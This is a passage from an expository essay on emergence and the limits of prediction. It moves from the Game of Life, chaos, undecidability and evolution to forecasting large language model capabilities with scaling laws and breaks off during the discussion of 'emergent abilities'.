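Hempel and Oppenheim were right that a claim of unpredictability is incomplete until someone specifies what information the forecaster may use. But a forecaster can only use theories that exist before the event. A theory published ten years later doesn't help her, even if it would have let her predict the event.

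### Laws of larger scales

In his 1972 essay *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the laws of elementary particles, but denied that people could reconstruct the rest of science from those laws. He thought that scientists need new laws and concepts at each larger scale, and that finding them is as fundamental as particle physics.

One of his examples was rigidity. If someone pushes one face of a solid block, all its atoms move together. McKenzie quotes Anderson's view that rigidity follows from the simple laws of physics but is not contained in them. The laws treat every position in space alike, but the atoms in a crystal form a pattern that singles out some positions. Physicists therefore describe the crystal with variables that do not appear in the laws for single atoms.

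Anderson's claim concerns what people can work out in practice. It gives them reason to expect surprises at each new scale, and the many states of matter that theorists failed to predict support his claim. It does not imply that the surprises continue once people have found the larger scale's own laws.

### Weak and strong emergence

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) called a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule its parts follow, the starting state and any outside influences, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step.

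His main example was the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each square of a grid is alive or dead, and has eight neighbours. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A live square survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. We can tell without running the game that an isolated two-by-two block of live squares will never change, because each live square has three live neighbours and no dead square nearby has more than two.

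The R pentomino, by contrast, is a pattern of only five live squares that grows irregularly and throws off debris. Nobody has found a way to tell whether it will grow forever except to run it, and running it shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau argues that even a Laplacian calculator would have to go through the steps, though much faster than we could. He admits he has no proof, only the fact that nobody knows a shortcut.

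*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection from the philosopher Wilson that this kind of emergence concerns only what people know. Bedau had already written that it does not depend on what anybody knows, since a shorter derivation either exists or doesn't. Even if one exists, a forecaster can't use it until someone finds it.

Weak emergence also differs from chaos. Bedau regards chaos as one source of weak emergence, but finds plenty of weak emergence in complex systems that are not chaotic. Chaos can also occur without weak emergence. The logistic map at r = 4 is chaotic, but an exact formula gives its future states without simulation.

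Bedau's discussion of gliders suggests that an observer can learn much of a weakly emergent system's repertoire. A glider is a pattern of five live squares in the Game of Life that moves one square diagonally every four steps. For most random starts, only a run will show whether a glider soon appears. But after watching many runs, an observer can estimate the share that produce one, which is most of them, and predict how many of the next hundred will. She will not learn from these runs about behaviour that arises only from very rare starts. Conway also proved that patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation, so some questions about it are *undecidable*, meaning that no single procedure can answer them correctly for every start.

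The philosopher David Chalmers used "weak" differently in his 2006 chapter *Weak and Strong Emergence*. He called something weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the laws that govern the parts, and strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from those laws even in principle. His example of strong emergence was consciousness.

Strong emergence would prevent anyone from deriving a system's repertoire from its parts, however powerful their computer, but people could still learn the repertoire by experience. Even if the smell of ammonia is strongly emergent, and so could not have been predicted before anyone had smelled it, a person who has opened one bottle can predict what the next will smell like.

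It is doubtful that capabilities are ever strongly emergent. In one version of strong emergence, the whole affects its parts through powers that do not come from the parts. Bedau called this version "uncomfortably like magic". He noticed that philosophers who wanted a scientific example kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them about 25 years old at the time. Lohse defends strong emergence as coherent, since it does not require a new substance such as a soul, but he finds no convincing case of it in the social sciences.

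### A shorter description that still predicts

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) treat emergence as closer to predictability than to unpredictability. They argue that a system with emergent properties must, at a minimum, have a coarse-grained description that is much shorter than the full one and still predicts what the system will do. They object to AI researchers' habit of calling any sudden or unexpected ability emergent.

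Their example is fluid dynamics. A glass of water contains about 8 × 10²⁴ molecules, and describing the position and velocity of each takes six numbers. But an engineer can predict how fast water will leave a small hole in the side using only the hole's depth below the surface. At 10 cm, the speed is √(2 × 9.8 × 0.1), or about 1.4 metres per second, ignoring friction. Emergence makes forecasting easier here, because without such a description she would have to follow every molecule.

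Someone has to find the short description first, however, and knowing the rule for the parts may not be enough. In the Game of Life, an obvious broad variable is the share of squares that are alive, p. If each square were alive or dead independently of its neighbours, Conway's rule would give

next p = 28p³(1 − p)⁵(3 − p)

For a random board with half its squares alive, this formula predicts that 27% will be alive after one step and 32% after two, before the share levels off at 37%. The first figure is right because the squares start out independent. But in actual runs on large boards, the share eventually falls to about 3%. The formula fails here because it leaves out the clusters that live squares soon form.

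Schmickl's *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) reports a similar contrast. His large-scale models of the Game of Life predicted well once he had fitted them to simulation data, while a model that went from the small scale to the large failed badly. Despite the title, this isn't strong emergence in Chalmers's sense, since a simulation that applies the rule square by square gets everything right. But it does suggest that people may be able to find a good short description only after watching the system. They could then use it to predict the kinds of behaviour they had seen, but might still miss a new kind.

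Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish systems such as crystals, whose order comes from many simple parts following simple rules, from systems such as organisms, brains and economies, which take in structure from complex surroundings. The distinction matters for capabilities because what a system can do may depend on what it has taken in. Two newborn babies with nearly identical brains may grow up speaking Finnish and Tamil, and nobody could predict which child will speak which language by studying their nerve cells alone.

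### Novelty, irreducibility, suddenness and surprise

Much of the confusion about emergence comes from treating these four as if they always occurred together. They often don't:

- **Novelty.** A pile of sand has a slope and a single grain does not, as Fromm points out. The slope can steepen gradually, anyone can work it out from where the grains lie, and it surprises nobody.
- **Suddenness.** When water boils at normal pressure, its density falls about 1,600-fold at a temperature that every cook knows. McKenzie does not count this as novelty, because a liquid and a gas differ only in degree. By taking water through high enough temperatures and pressures, one can turn the liquid into gas without any jump.
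- **Surprise.** If someone could double the thickness of a 0.1 mm sheet of paper 42 times, it would reach about 440,000 km, which is further than the Moon. The thickness is simply the sum of the layers.
- **Irreducibility.** If Broad was right, nobody can deduce the smell of ammonia from its structure. But the smell is familiar, and it grows stronger gradually as more gas escapes.

The last example also involves novelty, since the atoms have no smell of their own. But novel behaviour can still follow from the theory of the parts, as the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield showed rigorously for four physical systems in work that McKenzie cites. Novelty can also appear gradually. As materials called spin ices cool, their atomic magnets settle smoothly into a distinctive kind of disorder.

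People can foresee a capability if they could derive it before it appears, using the information and computing power they have. Suddenness matters mainly to forecasters who extend a trend without knowing what causes it. The logistic map abruptly starts to alternate between two values at r = 3, but anyone who knows the rule can calculate that threshold exactly. Conversely, a capability that improved slowly for years could still be one that nobody thought of beforehand.

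### Schelling's neighbourhoods

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a good test of these meanings because its rule is simple. Agents of two types, A and B, occupy a grid. In the version that Lohse describes, an agent moves only when more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. From a random start, the agents consistently sort into blocks of As and blocks of Bs, although being in a minority is not enough to make an agent move.

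With eight neighbours, an agent is discontented if six or more are of the other type. In an even random mix, the chance of that is 37 in 256, or about 14%, so most agents are content at first. But when an A moves out of a mostly B area, the remaining As there have fewer neighbours of their own type, and some may become discontented too. Wherever the A arrives, it may have the same effect on the Bs.

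Yet the preferences do not make segregation inevitable. If the agents fill the board in a checkerboard pattern, each interior agent has four neighbours of each type. Three of an edge agent's five neighbours are of the other type, as are two of a corner agent's three. These shares are all below 70%, so every agent is content and none moves.

The segregation is novel, since a single agent cannot be segregated, and it surprised many people when they first saw it. It is not emergent in Broad's sense or strongly emergent, because the archangel could work it out from the agents' rule and starting positions. "Random boards end up in blocks" is also a rough version of the short, predictive description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. The segregation is weakly emergent if no one can derive the final pattern without simulating the moves, and Lohse, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, thinks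 no one can.

Bedau accepts that someone who knows a system's rule and all the relevant conditions can in principle predict a weakly emergent state with certainty by simulating the system. But he thinks this is so unlike ordinary prediction that some people might refuse to call it prediction. Lohse takes him to agree with those people, which goes a little further than what Bedau wrote.

Lohse replies that computers can run through the steps faster than they happen. If a real neighbourhood resembled the model in all relevant respects, a simulation completed today would forecast its segregation years ahead, and researchers could trace how the individual moves led to it. Weather forecasting supports his view, since meteorologists simulate the atmosphere step by step, finish before the weather arrives, and we still call the result a prediction.

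His reply works better for path questions than for repertoire questions, because each simulation covers only one starting arrangement. A full board of 50 by 50 squares, with equal numbers of As and Bs, has more than 10⁷⁵⁰ possible arrangements. A researcher who ran a few hundred random ones would conclude that the agents always segregate, and she would be right about almost any start she was likely to try. But the model's repertoire also includes the checkerboard, a stable and perfectly mixed neighbourhood. She would practically never draw it by chance, and would have to find it by thinking about the rule.

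### Chaos and the fall of the Berlin Wall

Lohse also examines the philosopher Achim Stephan's argument that chaos is a form of strong emergence. Stephan argued that if a society is chaotic, tiny differences can change its whole course, and since nobody can measure a society exactly, its future is unpredictable in principle. His example was Berlin in November 1989. A spokesman for East Germany's ruling party improvised an answer at a press conference, the Wall opened that night, and the history of both German states changed direction.

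One objection is that chaos is deterministic, so a Laplacian social scientist who knew the laws of social behaviour and the exact state of East Germany could have calculated what the spokesman would say. Lohse accepts this but thinks it misses the point, because humans will never have such knowledge, so for them the limit might as well be one of principle. The objection is stronger than he allows, because Chalmers's definition requires that the behaviour be impossible to deduce even in principle. If inexact measurement were enough for strong emergence, the logistic map at r = 4 would qualify too, even though a one-line rule determines all its behaviour.

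Lohse puts more weight on the lack of evidence that societies are chaotic. To show that a society is chaotic, researchers would need a mathematical model that fits it and depends sensitively on the starting state. They would have to decide where the system ends (for example, whether a model of East Germany should include West Germany and the Cold War), which variables to measure, and how to separate the system's own dynamics from outside shocks. They would also need long, accurate records, which hardly exist. Even for stock markets, which have far better data than most of social life, researchers dispute the evidence for chaos.

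A large effect from a small cause does not show that a system is chaotic either. A light touch can send a marble over the ridge between two hollows, but the marble's motion is not chaotic. By that November, the Wall may similarly have been so close to falling that a small event could bring it down. Lohse argues that a striking story cannot establish chaos in societies, but does not claim to have ruled it out.

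Rough forecasts may still be possible when exact ones fail. Lohse makes this point against a different argument, by the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that organisations are unpredictable because their behaviour depends on internal structures that outsiders cannot know in enough detail. Lohse answers that sociologists have found stable patterns in how organisations behave, and can use them to say which developments are likely, even if they get details wrong. He thinks an argument for strong emergence in societies would have to rule out even these rough forecasts. Chaos does not rule them out, since a forecaster who can no longer predict a chaotic system's path can still use its long-run averages.

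Lohse separates the unpredictability of future states from the unpredictability of the kinds of property a new arrangement will have. He puts chaos under the first and Broad's chemistry under the second. Berlin belongs with chaos in this respect, whether or not East Germany was a chaotic system. West Germany's constitution had called for German unity since 1949, so reunification had been a known possibility for forty years, but in October 1989 people still could not say whether or when it would happen.

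## Arguments that a system's capabilities cannot be worked out in advance

Several thinkers have argued that, for some systems, nobody can work out beforehand what the system is able to do. This differs from the case of German reunification, which people in 1989 at least knew was possible. Some hold that the only way to find out what a system can do is to run it, and others that no general method can answer the question. Karl Popper argued that to foresee a new idea is already to have it, and a group of biological theorists argued that nobody can list the possibilities.

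### Systems that may have no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram studied rows of cells that are each black or white. At every step, a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule sets the middle cell's new colour for each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and otherwise white. A single black cell grows into an intricate pattern of nested triangles. Yet we can work out without running the rule that after 1,024 steps only two cells will be black, each 1,024 places from the original one. Two steps of rule 90 have the same effect as one step that applies the rule to the cells two places away on either side. Four steps are equivalent to one step using the cells four places away,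 and ten doublings give 1,024.

Nobody has found a shortcut like this for rule 30, whose pattern looks random. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) gives another example, Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of black and white squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward one square. It wanders irregularly for about 10,000 steps, then starts repeating a cycle of 104 steps that carries it away in a straight line for ever. People learned this by running the rule, and nobody knows another way to derive it.

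According to *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), Wolfram conjectured that most systems have a property he called *computational irreducibility*, meaning that there is no shortcut to a later step. The argument from this conjecture has three premises: most complex systems are irreducible, forecasting an irreducible system takes about as much computing as running it, and someone who has to go through every step cannot know what the system will do until they have, in effect, watched it happen. If all three are true, nobody can foresee a new kind of behaviour in such a system except by producing it in a simulation.

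The first premise is hard to state exactly, because a program might avoid the system's own steps but take others that are nearly the same. Zwirn therefore calls a process irreducible only if every program that computes step n must produce, along the way, results from which each earlier step can be computed with very little extra work. Rule 90 fails this test because the doubling method reaches step 1,024 without passing through step 1,023. Zwirn acknowledges that nobody has yet proved that any process passes this test.

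The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld challenged the third premise in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). Forecasters rarely need the colour of every cell. A coarse-grained description, which leaves out detail, may have a shortcut even if the full description has none.

To look for such descriptions, they divided the row into blocks of N cells. They ran a rule for N steps on every possible set of three neighbouring blocks and recorded what the middle block became. Then they tried to sort the blocks into fewer types, so that a block's new type depended only on its own old type and its neighbours' old types. If two sets of blocks with the same types produced middle blocks of different types, they had to try another sorting or another N. They accepted only sortings that worked exactly for every starting row.

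Rule 146 is their best example. It makes a cell black if the cell and both its neighbours are black, or if the cell is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The pattern looks random on a small scale, but anyone can check by hand that three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row. Longer black runs therefore lose one cell from each end at every step, and no new run of three can form. If we sort blocks of three cells into "all black" and "not all black", a block will be all black after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks are all black now.

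This lets us make a forecast. Suppose a ring of a million cells starts with each cell black or white at random. A run of three black cells after 20 steps requires a run of 43 black cells at the start, so the chance of finding a run of three anywhere at that point is less than one in eight million. We know this without running any steps, although we still cannot say which cells will be black.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained descriptions of 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. In their longer 2006 report, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspected that they had failed on these rules only because they lacked computing power. The number of ways to assign blocks of cells to two types rises from 65,534 for blocks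 of four cells to over four billion for blocks of five.

But not all 240 rules are predictable, because a coarse-grained description may be as hard to forecast as the original. Rule 110, for instance, can run any computer program. Using blocks of 12 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could leave out 1,131 of the 4,096 block types, which saves some work but leaves a system just as complex. They also found one predictable description of rule 110, but it is trivial. It records only the sequence white, black, white, black, white, which can appear only at the start, so the description is blank from the first step onward.

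They did somewhat better with another automaton that can run any program. It has 14 colours and an incomplete rule, and when they filled the gaps by letting cells keep their colours, they found a description with four types of block that never change. This description captures three kinds of lasting structure and omits everything more complicated. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) draws too strong a conclusion from such work when it attributes irreducibility to "our failure to identify the relevant variables". The pressure of a gas follows a simple law although its molecules move chaotically, but that does not mean every system has a simple law for the things people want to know.

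If its first premise is true, the no-shortcut argument establishes that predicting a system's exact path takes a lot of computing. Forecasting step 1,000,000 would take about a million steps of computation, though *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out that a faster computer can still get there before the system does. The argument does not establish that the system's repertoire is unknowable. For example, Rule 146 can never form a new run of three black cells, and a few lines of reasoning prove this for every starting state, whether or not the rule's detailed pattern has a shortcut.

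### Questions that no single method can answer

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that some questions have no general method for answering them, however much computing power a forecaster has. He imagined a simple computer, the *Turing machine*, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can run any program that an ordinary computer can. Some programs eventually stop and others run for ever. The *halting problem* is to find one method that determines, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop, and no such method exists.

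*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) uses Fermat's last theorem to show how hard this can be. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A program could try one set of numbers after another and stop only if it found a counterexample. To know whether the program stops, one has to know whether the theorem is true.

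Turing's proof starts from the assumption that there is a perfect tester, which always determines correctly whether a program will stop. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the tester to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the result is yes, D runs for ever, and if it is no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops only if the result was no, and runs for ever only if the result was yes. The result is wrong in both cases, so a perfect tester cannot exist.

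In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended this result to what programs can do. He proved that no general method can settle any question about which outputs a program gives for which inputs, unless the answer is the same for all programs. This is *Rice's theorem*. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) uses the example of whether a program squares its input. For any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M and then, if M stops, squares the number it received. The new program squares numbers only if M stops, so a perfect test for squaring would solve the halting problem. Since squaring is a capability, Rice's theorem is directly relevant to the repertoire question.

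The theorem also applies to systems that look nothing like computers, if they can run any program. In the Game of Life, Conway's grid of live and dead squares, a pattern called a glider gun sends out a glider, a small moving pattern, every 30 steps. In a stream of gliders, a glider can stand for 1 and a gap for 0. Two gliders that collide in the right way destroy each other. When a gun's stream crosses one that carries a message, each glider in the message removes a glider from the gun's stream and each gap lets one through, so the gun's stream comes out with the message's 1s and 0s exchanged. Other collisions perform the other basic operations of a computer, and an endless grid provides unlimited memory. Therefore, no general method can tell whether a starting pattern will eventually die out.

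Moore showed that a single moving particle can simulate a Turing machine. In his idealised system, a ball bounces between a finite number of curved mirrors. The digits of the ball's starting position represent the symbols on the machine's tape, and the bounces change and shift those digits as the machine would. Asking whether the ball will ever reach a certain region is then equivalent to asking whether the machine will halt, which no algorithm can decide in every case.

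In a chaotic system such as the logistic map at r = 4, a better measurement extends the forecast: each extra binary digit in the starting measurement lets a forecaster predict about one step further ahead. But in Moore's system, even a forecaster who knew every digit would have no general method for telling whether the ball will ever reach the region.

She also cannot predict long-run averages, as she could for a chaotic system such as the logistic map. Moore showed that no general method can calculate these averages for his systems, or even determine whether the systems are chaotic. This unpredictability does not require the rapid growth of errors that makes chaos hard to forecast. In one of his examples, small errors grow more slowly than exponentially.

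Gu and colleagues applied the argument to magnets. They considered an infinite flat grid of tiny magnets, each of which has two possible states and interacts only with its four neighbours. The interactions follow a pattern that repeats from block to block. Gu and colleagues chose this pattern so that, when the grid has the least possible energy, successive rows of blocks contain successive steps of a cellular automaton. An external magnetic field along one edge sets the automaton's starting state.

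Gu and colleagues then added large blocks in which every magnet takes state 1 if a cell of the automaton is alive and 0 if it is dead. The share of magnets in state 1 across the whole grid depends on the average share of live cells over an endless run, which no general method can calculate. Even a physicist who knew every interaction in such a material would therefore have no general way to calculate how strongly magnetised it is. Gu and colleagues read Philip Anderson as claiming that, for infinitely large systems, nobody could derive the large-scale laws from the small-scale ones even in principle. Their proof supports that claim for one class of systems.

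All these results rely on the same argument. If a system can run any program, questions about its eventual behaviour include halting questions. No method answers every halting question, so no method answers every question about what the system will eventually do. The reasoning is valid, but a system needs unlimited space or unlimited precision to run any program, and no laboratory has either.

*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) explains that in constructions like Moore's, each extra square of tape requires about twice the precision. If his mirrors stood in a box 10 cm wide and someone could place the ball to within the width of an atom, its position could encode about 30 binary digits in each direction, or about 60 squares of tape. A Turing machine with a tape that short must either stop or repeat an earlier state, so whether it stops is decidable.

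Knowing that a question is decidable may not help much in practice. Any run on a 10-by-10 Game of Life board must eventually start repeating, but the board has as many possible arrangements as the row of 100 switches, so a forecaster might have to wait trillions of years for that to happen.

Physicists disagree about how much results about infinite systems matter. In Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025), David Wolpert calls them profound but says they have "no implications for humans". Moore thinks it is solipsistic to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. Gu and colleagues answer that physicists understand real materials through concepts such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite ones. That is a good reason to study infinite grids, but it does not make the magnetisation of a finite magnet undecidable.

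The theorems also don't rule out answers in individual cases. Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1995, so we now know that the program in Moore's example never stops. Quanta Magazine reports that physicists might still calculate copper's energy gap, the minimum energy needed to excite it from its lowest state, even though no general method can determine whether a material has one. Naoto Shiraishi, a physicist who proved a related result, said, "If you think too generally, you will fail." Programmers also don't have to deal with arbitrary programs, because they can choose to write ones whose behaviour they can prove.

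Gu and colleagues add that for any such property, there must be some grid whose value nobody can prove. If a proof existed for every grid, a computer could find each value by searching through all possible proofs, and that would be a general method. But what people can prove depends on the axioms they start from, and stronger axioms may settle a case that weaker ones leave open.

Undecidability means that no single method can answer every question about what systems in an unlimited class can do, or every question about a system's endless future. It does not prevent anyone from calculating a system's state at a given step. For example, anyone who knows the exact starting pattern in the Game of Life can find its state at step 1,000 by working through 1,000 steps.

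### Predicting a discovery without making it

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects history and no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. His argument applies only to the extent that history depends on new knowledge.

The second premise rests on a point of logic, that people cannot know today what they will first know tomorrow. If a physicist in 1900 had predicted that the theory of relativity would first appear in 1905, and had set out the theory and the reasons for it, the theory would have first appeared in 1900 and the prediction would have been false.

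Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, gave a simpler illustration in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel. His friend asks what a wheel is, so the man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. He then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the future, because he has just invented it by describing it.

But people can predict that a problem will be solved without knowing the solution. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to have the sequence of human DNA within 15 years, and the researchers announced in 2003 that they had finished. Nobody knew the sequence in 1990, but the planners knew what kind of answer they were looking for and had methods that already worked on short pieces of DNA.

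A forecaster may be right about a capability without knowing how to achieve it. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, three decades later than they predicted. But they could describe the capability without knowing how the winning machine would work.

Popper's point also does not apply to discoveries that confirm an existing idea. Einstein calculated in 1915 how much the Sun's gravity should bend starlight, and astronomers confirmed his prediction in 1919 by measuring the effect. Popper accepted that social scientists can predict that certain developments will occur under certain conditions.

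MacIntyre's example is harder to answer, because the Stone Age man has no word for a wheel. He could still predict, in words he already had, that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones. Whether that counts as predicting the wheel depends on how precisely a prediction has to describe it. His rough description would be enough for someone who wanted to know whether large stone monuments would become easier to build, but it would not help anyone foresee pottery wheels, water mills or clocks.

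Popper's argument shows that nobody can fully describe a new idea before someone first has it. The part of a system's repertoire that depends on new ideas is therefore unpredictable. The argument does not rule out predicting a capability in rough terms or estimating when it will arrive.

### Uses that nobody can list

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that evolution has no state space fixed in advance. To write a law of motion, physicists must first choose the variables that determine the state space, such as position and momentum. In evolution, the variables that matter are the traits and functions on which natural selection acts, such as floating or hearing. New functions keep appearing, and Longo and colleagues claim that nobody can list them beforehand, because the possible uses of any organ are indefinite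 in number and have no natural order. If so, nobody can define the state space, so nobody can write a law that determines the course of evolution.

Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder. In their account, water got into the lungs of some fish, which left a sac that contained both air and water. The right proportions of each keep a fish from sinking or rising, so an organ for breathing acquired a new use. The bladder also became a place where a worm or bacterium could evolve to live. They call this *enablement*, because the bladder makes the worm's evolution possible without causing it.

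They then ask whether anyone could name all the new uses that parts of the human body might acquire in the next three million years. They answer no, because one would have to list every environment in which people might live, and could never know the list was complete. They conclude that "we do not even know what 'can' happen".

Longo and colleagues deny that evolution has a fixed set of possible states. This is a bolder claim than undecidability, although *Biological arrow of time* (2024) expects to find parallels between the two. In the Game of Life, all the possible states are easy to describe, since each square is either alive or dead, but no general method can determine which patterns will eventually arise.

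An obvious objection is that every fish is an arrangement of atoms, and physics already covers all such arrangements. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a similar space for genes in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), an imaginary "Library of Mendel" that contains every possible genome. Proteins form another such space, with 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible chains of 200 amino acids. A short program could list them in order, though the universe has not existed long enough to produce more than a tiny fraction of them. If a fish evolved a new protein of this length, that protein would already be on the list.

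Longo and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that physics can explain how an existing heart works. They also do not base their case on the unmade proteins, because a glass too settles into only one of many possible arrangements, yet physicists describe it in a fixed state space. They reply that function is not one of the physical variables. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and a list of atomic positions does not show which of these effects keeps the animal alive.

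They are right about that, but the point is about descriptions, and a missing description does not change what is physically possible. Laplace's demon would have the same difficulty with rain until someone specified which arrangements of molecules counted as rain.

Their claim that nobody could list the uses even in principle is also weaker than it looks, because a complete list could exist even if we could not tell that it was complete. Suppose a part counts as useful if animals that have it leave more offspring than otherwise similar animals that lack it. Given finite space, time and precision, the demon could apply this test to every possible animal in every possible environment. No human could do so, but the demon's list would include the swim bladder, though not by name. Longo and colleagues stress that evolution depends partly on random quantum events. This randomness affects which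 possibilities occur, but, as they acknowledge, quantum physics itself uses state spaces defined in advance.

People can also foresee some functions without a complete list of them. Longo and colleagues themselves mention that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved similar camera-like eyes, which suggests that a biologist who knew optics could have predicted such an eye. The swim bladder is even simpler. A fish whose body is 7% denser than fresh water will neither sink nor rise if it carries gas equal to 7% of its body's volume. Anyone who understood why things float could have worked this out before the first swim bladder evolved.

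The argument therefore shows that people cannot write a complete list of biological functions in advance and know that it is complete. This unpredictability concerns the repertoire of functions and comes mainly from missing concepts and limited computing power. The argument gives no reason to think that a particular function is unforeseeable once someone has thought to ask about it. A biologist studying the earliest jawed fish could have calculated how much gas they needed to float, but she might never have thought to ask whether bones from their jaws would one day help animals to hear.

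## Large language models: forecasting what the next model can do

Developers of large language models are in much the same position as that biologist. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Before training a bigger one, developers can calculate fairly well how accurately it will predict. They know much less about which tasks it will be able to do, including some that nobody has thought to ask about.

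### An average that falls smoothly

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* at that point is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which may number in the billions, to reduce the average loss over a huge body of text. The parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model.

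A *scaling law* is a formula that relates this average loss to the size of the model and the amount of text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler letters is

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers fit the other five numbers to the results of smaller models. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because no model can predict with certainty which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. The computing needed for training is proportional to N × D. If developers choose N and D to minimize the loss for a given amount of computing, the loss above E is proportional to that amount raised to the power −ab/(a + b). If a and b were both 0.3, this power would be −0.15, and a hundred times as much computing would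 halve the loss above E.

Wei, Tay and colleagues report in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. But a forecaster can easily miss them in small models by trying too few values for settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Lourie and colleagues fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. When they used the best of 4 or 16 settings at each size, they found no usable law. The law was visible with 64 settings and accurate with 256.

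Someone who could forecast the loss exactly still would not know whether the next model can add. Suppose one token in a million is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses digits at random has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on those tokens, and a model that always gets them right has a loss near zero. Learning to add would therefore lower the average loss, which is around 2, by about two millionths, too little to notice.

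*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares forecasting a model's capabilities to forecasting the weather, where seasonal averages are more predictable than individual days. The comparison works well for averages, since a model's average performance across many tasks is also easier to predict than its performance on one. But developers, unlike weather forecasters, have no list of the possible outcomes.

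The loss does carry some information about capabilities. According to Lourie and colleagues, earlier research found that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size or design and nobody could have predicted those capabilities. If so, researchers can infer from equal losses that two such models have the same capabilities, but not what those capabilities are.

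### Abilities that only the larger models had

The best-known example of a sudden ability comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. Ganguli and colleagues report that every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

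Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict these abilities simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. This is true, but it rules out only one way of forecasting. In the logistic map, the steady population levels below r = 3 show no sign of the coming alternation, but the population recovers more slowly from small disturbances as r approaches 3, which is a sign of the change.

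In one case, a plausible explanation for a model's failure turned out to be wrong. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on the standard version of the test. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its design, which processes text only from left to right, and proposed training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. Google's PaLM later passed with the same left-to-right design because of its greater scale. The largest PaLM used about eight times as much computing in training as the largest GPT-3.

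The size at which an ability appears can also change. Wei and colleagues note that better training data or a different method may lower it. When one group trained models further on tasks phrased as instructions, models with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse at new tasks, and the training helped only at around 100 billion. Soon afterwards, another group got the same technique to work in smaller models of a different design.

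### When every symbol has to be right

Suppose an answer has ten symbols and a grader gives credit only if all ten are correct. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of credit is p¹⁰.

| Chance that each symbol is right | Average number of wrong symbols | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
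| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

A model that improves steadily from the first row to the last will seem to learn nothing for a long time and then to learn everything at once. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most reported jumps arise in this way. They assumed for illustration that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N. The chance of getting an answer of L tokens entirely right is then

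accuracy = exp(−L × (c/N)ᵏ)

where c and k are positive constants. Nothing in this formula is sudden, but for long answers it stays near zero over a wide range of sizes before it climbs.

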